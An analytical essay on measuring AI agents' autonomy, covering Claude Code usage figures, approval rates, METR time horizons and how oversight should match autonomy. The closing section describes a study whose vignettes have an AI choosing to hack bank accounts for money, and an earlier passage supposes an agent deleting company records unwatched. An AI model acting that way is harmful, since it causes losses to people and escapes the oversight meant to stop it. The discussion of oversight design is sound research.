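Anthropic's February 2026 study drew on usage records to measure agents' independence. For Claude Code, the company recorded how long the agent worked in each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

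The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic took this as a sign that better models were not the whole explanation, and that users may also have been building trust and trying more ambitious tasks. This is reasonable, though people don't all adopt a new model on the same day, which would blur any jump.

Anthropic acknowledged that turn length is in some ways a poor proxy for autonomy. If a model became twice as fast, its turns would take half as long for the same work, even though it needed no more help. A program that only waited for a file to arrive could have turns lasting days.

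The study also shows that counting only one kind of intervention can be misleading. Newer users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Suppose a beginner and an expert each have 100 turns with an agent, which takes ten actions per turn. The beginner approves all 1,000 actions and interrupts five times, while the expert lets the agent act without approval and interrupts nine times. An evaluator who counted only interruptions would think the expert's agent was less independent, although the expert stepped in 9 times and the beginner 1,005 times, including approvals.

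Approvals also vary in how much they matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Most of the individual actions were probably harmless, but Anthropic suspected that many users were approving them without reading them, which would leave those users formally in the loop but deciding very little. Decisions about plans matter more under the 2016 definition, because a user who rejects a plan helps select the course of action.

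Anthropic had a reason to publish these figures, since it was replacing approval of each action with an automatic check. The standard settings still required manual approval in February, but on 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, except for users who had set a different default. Agents will therefore seem more independent to anyone comparing approval rates before and after August, even if neither the model nor users' trust in it changed.

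Anthropic examined almost a million actions that its customers' agents took using its models outside Claude Code. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

The company had Claude rate these actions for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings for similar kinds of work:

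| Work | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| routine checks that a computer system is healthy | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The autonomy ratings help identify work that nobody is watching, but a high score does not indicate sophisticated planning. Meeting reminders rank well above repairs to live software, much as a thermostat outranks an aircraft whose planner is not in use. Anthropic could not see its customers' whole systems, so a person may have later checked some actions that appeared independent, and some may have been simulations.

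### Five hours and 42 minutes

Anthropic compared its own figures with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Only one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that the two measures aren't directly comparable, but still concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

That conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from these two numbers. An agent that does five hours' worth of human work in 40 minutes would fit both figures without having any unused ability. Users also have good reason to check on an agent that fails half the time, so they may be relying on it about as much as they should, as NASA perhaps was when its engineers closely controlled the early Mars rovers.

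Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that at least some of the earlier interventions had become unnecessary. Improvements to the agent and the staff's four additional months of experience with it may both have contributed.

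In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. The figure combines the two meanings of autonomy, and it isn't an independent measurement because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Suppose Claude designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it and decides what to try next, while a researcher reads the results each evening and can stop the work. Claude is autonomous under the 2016 definition because it composes and selects courses of action within limits that someone set. On the scale from Feng and colleagues, the researcher is a consultant or an approver, depending on how often Claude asks her for advice, so the work is not fully autonomous. A claim that a quarter of Anthropic's AI research was autonomous could therefore be true under a capability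 definition and false under a strict independence definition.

The remaining 74% is just as ambiguous, because it may include both research that Claude can't lead and research that it could lead but that Anthropic has assigned to people. The rise since February could come from better models, managers' willingness to hand over more work, or both. To separate these explanations, Anthropic could let Claude attempt a random sample of the projects that people still lead and compare the results.

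### Matching the measure to the decision

A developer deciding whether a model is dangerous should give more weight to its capability than to its autonomy. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money entirely by itself with one that needs a user to click "approve". The second agent would pass a safety test in which agents work alone, because no one would be there to click, but its risks are similar because anyone who wants the money can click. Changing an agent's settings can remove its restrictions, so the developer needs to know what it could do without them.

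Independence still matters for safety. If two agents are equally capable of deleting a company's records, the one that acts while everyone is asleep can do more damage before anybody stops it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend matching the strength of oversight to the level of autonomy, with periodic reviews for restricted systems and possibly continuous monitoring for highly autonomous ones. A company would learn little from a time horizon about which kind of oversight it already has.

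Someone choosing an agent for difficult work also needs a measure of capability, but a 50% horizon on METR's tasks is probably the wrong one. A bank might require 99% reliability from an agent that changes its payment software. It would learn more by testing the agent on past faults in the bank's own code and having its engineers check whether the repairs actually fixed the faults.

The number and length of interventions are more useful for staffing. Suppose a session with an agent lasts an hour and each intervention takes five minutes. One person could support two agents at 5.4 interventions per session, or three at 3.3. These are upper limits, because two agents may need help at the same time, and the count leaves out cases where an agent needs help but doesn't ask for it.

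If an agent causes harm, a court may want to know who chose what the agent did. Ordinary people's judgments seem to depend on this too. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 people to judge stories in which an AI system made money by hacking bank accounts. Each person read one of three versions and rated from 0 to 100 how far the AI and its user had caused the losses:

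| Version of the story | AI's average rating | User's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 |

Much of the perceived responsibility shifted once the AI chose the means (weak autonomy), but there was no significant further change when it also chose the goal (strong autonomy). This fits the Board's decision to define autonomy by the choice of courses of action rather than goals.

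The experiment also changed the user's request, from an order to commit a crime in the first version to an innocent request in the second, so people may have rated her lower partly because she had done nothing wrong. That can't fully explain why the AI's rating rose, since it hacked the accounts in both versions. To apply the distinction to a real agent, an investigator would need a record of what the user asked for, which options the agent considered and who picked one. Time horizons and approval counts don't include that information.
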